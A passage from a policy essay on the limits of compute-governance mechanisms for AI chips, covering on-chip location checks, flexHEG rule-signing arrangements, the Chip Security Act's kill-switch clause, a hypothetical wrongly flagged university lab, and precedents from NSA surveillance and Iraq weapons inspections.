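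How well each limit holds depends on who would have to break it. A technical limit holds until someone alters the device. A legal limit holds until an official ignores the law or the legislature changes it. An institutional limit that divides control holds unless several bodies act together to abuse that control.

### Limits built into the chip

One limit is to collect less data, because data that is never collected can't be misused. A location check already collects very little, and Petrie and colleagues describe a version that collects even less. The chip contacts the landmark without identifying itself, measures the delay, and reports only that it is in a permitted area. If chips need a reply from the landmark to keep running, anonymity also makes it harder for the landmark's operator to disable one customer's chips by ignoring their requests.

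Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that checks like these allow "deliberate verification, not arbitrary surveillance", because owners know what they are proving and can refuse an illegal demand. This is an advantage over a hidden sensor, but the right to refuse gives owners little protection if they lose their licence to run the chips for using it.

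Publishing a check's source code lets outsiders confirm what it collects. The program that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence installs on customers' servers is open source and can read data but not change it, according to TecnoAndroid. However, outsiders can't tell from the code what Nvidia does with the readings once they reach its cloud service, which matters more now that the tool is becoming compulsory for some customers.

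A technical limit also lasts only as long as the software enforces it. If a manufacturer can update a chip remotely, whoever signs the updates can remove the limit. The designers of the flexHEG, a proposed guarantee processor sealed in with an AI chip, have two partial solutions.

One limit is a baseline ruleset, a permanent set of permitted computations that a chip falls back on when its licence or its rules expire. It might allow any work on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world, and approved models on larger clusters. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. But it is hard to force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it might stay open for as long as the chip works. Early versions of the flexHEG would probably not have a baseline ruleset, because one is difficult to build.

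The other is a ratchet, which allows rules to become looser but never stricter. Owners would then have no reason to fear new restrictions. But the regulator couldn't force them to install a security fix, and it couldn't add a restriction after discovering a new danger. A ratchet therefore makes most sense for rules that start out very strict.

Someone could also weaken a design before anyone uses it. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency put subtle flaws into two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries design the hardware together and justify each choice to one another.

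### Who may change the rules?

The flexHEG design leaves open who would sign changes to its rules. The signer could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments.

| Who must approve a change | Main protection | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's owner | Nobody else can impose a rule | The owner can drop a rule at any time, unless it has locked itself in for a fixed period |
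| One government | Quick decisions | That government can impose whatever it likes |
| Every member of a small group of states | No state can use the rules for its own political ends | One refusal blocks a change, even an urgent one |
| A set share of votes, such as seven out of ten | A state with few votes can't block a change | Seven votes can gang up on the other three |

In the last case, the majority could slow down a type of chip that only one rival uses. Major powers would therefore probably insist on a veto. If each member had a veto, the state least worried about AI would decide how strict the rules could be.

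Expiry dates make disagreement more dangerous. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every approver must sign each update, and each update expires after a limited time, such as three months. Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, share control, and the current rules expire on 31 March. C refuses to sign new ones unless A hands over its best model. If they don't reach agreement in time, every chip locks on 1 April. If C has secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips, it gains from the deadlock.

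The designers could let some of the approvers extend the old rules, but they would have to decide how many signatures to require. If one is enough, A can agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the looser ones for its own data centres. If it takes two, A and B can threaten C with a shutdown. Chips could attest to which version of the rules they are running, which would expose some cheating, but a government could claim that the chips it had left on the old rules were lost in transit. A baseline ruleset would make a deadlock less harmful, since everyday work could continue.

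Dividing control of operating licences among several states can protect chip owners or expose them, depending on how many states must approve a licence. Suppose five states hold keys. If a chip needs a licence from any one of them, all five must refuse before its owner loses access. If it needs all five signatures, any one state can switch it off. The first rule protects owners much better, but it also lets a single friendly government keep a smuggler's chips running.

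### What the Chip Security Act leaves to Commerce

Legal limits can cover what officials may use a power for, how long they keep data, who they share it with, and when they need a warrant. They can also give people notice and a right to appeal, and set an end date for the power. Huizenga's June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act has some of these limits. It targets chips for AI data centres and requires Commerce to consult the public before writing the rules. The proposed rules are due 270 days after enactment and the final rules after a year, which leaves about three months for comments if Commerce uses all the time allowed.

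The text is much weaker on review and appeal. Commerce must assess the chip security mechanisms two years after enactment and then once a year for three years. The assessments can stop after that, although the requirements continue. It also adopts the section of the 2018 export control law that exempts decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court.

The Act's best-known safeguard concerns kill switches. Nothing in the section may "be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Act therefore does not order Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid Commerce from requiring one either.

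The difference matters because a future Secretary could argue that Commerce's power to study and later require "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use covers a switch that disables smuggled chips. A company could reply that the Act's purpose is to detect diversion, and that the clause shows Congress didn't want kill switches. That argument is reasonable, but the exemption from ordinary court challenges would make it harder to bring.

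Supporters have described the clause as stronger than it is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", but the wording it quotes only prevents the bill from being construed as requiring them. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank, told members of Congress that the clause "ensures" that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function.

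The bill has nevertheless become narrower. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes an earlier version that would have had Commerce assess ways to slow a chip down or disable it with a kill switch. The June text omits that study. But the key phrase has hardly changed since a July 2025 House draft, in which nothing was to be construed "as directing" Commerce to require a kill switch.

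Congress could explicitly ban such a mandate with one sentence, "The Secretary may not require a kill switch." Commerce could then require one only if Congress passed another law, whereas under the June text a Secretary might try to do so with a new regulation.

### A wrongly flagged university lab

Suppose a government keeps a register of AI chips and issues the licences they need to run. A university lab owns 800 H100s, worth about $25 million at 2025 prices, and uses them to study proteins. The chips normally respond to a landmark server within 2 milliseconds, which means they are within 300 km of it.

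The lab moves its chips to a new building, where a slow firewall raises the reply time to 15 milliseconds. With a reply that slow, the chips could be up to 2,250 km away, far enough to be in a forbidden country. The software flags them as possibly smuggled, twelve days before their licences expire.

Under a broad security mandate, the law lets officials use the system against any threat to national security, keep records indefinitely and issue secret orders. An analyst looks up the lab's staff and finds two visiting researchers from the forbidden country. A secret order makes the university's internet company hand over traffic logs, which show that the lab regularly exchanges large files with a university in that country. Both facts are innocent, but the analyst treats them as support for the flag and tells the licence office not to renew.

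Twelve days later, the chips stop working. The lab's director calls the manufacturer, which finds nothing wrong with the hardware and isn't allowed to mention the order. The director can't appeal because nobody has told her a decision was made. The flag stays on file, and a year later it delays the university's application to buy new servers. Nobody has read a private message, and the analyst may have acted in good faith.

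Under tight limits, the law covers only owners of at least 500 H100s, so another department with 64 chips isn't in the register. Officials may use the register only to find diverted chips. They must send the lab a notice with the measurement attached within two days, and the lab's licences continue to renew unless an independent reviewer finds good evidence that the chips have left the country.

The software is public, so the lab's network engineer runs the check herself. In an afternoon, she traces the delay to the firewall and gives the landmark a direct connection, which cuts the reply time to 2 milliseconds. An inspector visits on the sixth day and counts 800 chips. The agency clears the flag, deletes the measurements after 90 days, and includes the case in its published total of false alarms.

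Under these rules, unlike under the broad mandate, an official could stop the lab's chips only by persuading the reviewer or by breaking the law in a way the lab would notice.

### Do tight limits help smugglers?

A smuggler would get the same notice and chance to appeal. If an appeal took 30 days, 800 smuggled chips could perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in that time at 40 per cent utilisation, less than a tenth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. But 10,000 chips could reach the threshold before the appeal ended. A law could allow an emergency stop for very large clusters, followed by a hearing within days.

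The other limits also have drawbacks. A smuggler could evade a threshold of 500 chips by setting up ten companies with 400 each. If officials delete records after 90 days, they may miss a pattern that takes a year to emerge. A judge could let them keep a named suspect's records for longer, but they would need to suspect somebody first. Publishing the software probably weakens enforcement the least, because a location check depends on a secret key in the chip, not on secret code.

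Tight limits are worth these drawbacks for most owners, because a wrongful shutdown does immediate harm and a small smuggler gains little from a month's delay. The case for tight limits is weaker if a single training run could be catastrophic.

### Have such limits held in practice?

Intelligence agencies have broken legal limits even under a court's supervision. From 2006, a secret American court let the NSA collect records of most Americans' phone calls, on condition that analysts searched only for numbers reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. In 2009, the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been checking new records daily against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. The judge wrote that this central safeguard had "never functioned effectively".

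The court had relied on the agency's own account for nearly three years, and the public learned of the problem only after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. In 2015, with the law behind the programme about to expire, Congress ended the bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. The episode supports setting expiry dates and giving outsiders access to the facts. It also suggests that limiting what an agency holds is safer than limiting what its staff may search for.

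Arms inspections have suffered when governments used them for other purposes. In the 1990s, a United Nations commission searched Iraq for banned weapons, and many of its inspectors were on loan from national governments. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq. The commission never recovered its credibility, and later that year the UN replaced it with a body that employed its own inspectors. The new inspectors didn't enter Iraq until November 2002. Spying was only one reason for the delay, but it gave Iraq a good argument against letting inspectors back in.

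Iraq is also the best evidence that narrow limits can make an inspection fail. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked nuclear material that countries had declared. Iraq meanwhile ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the inspectors regularly visited. An AI regulator that checked only registered chips could miss a hidden data centre in the same way.

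Sastry and colleagues give inspections some credit for the small number of countries with nuclear weapons, although North Korea still built them. They also note that the system grew in response to crises. After inspections failed in Iraq, the IAEA's members approved a stronger model agreement in 1997. Countries that accept it must give inspectors more information and access to more places, but can still shield commercial secrets during a visit. The inspectors gained these wider powers through a new written agreement that each country had to accept, not through a broad reading of the old one.
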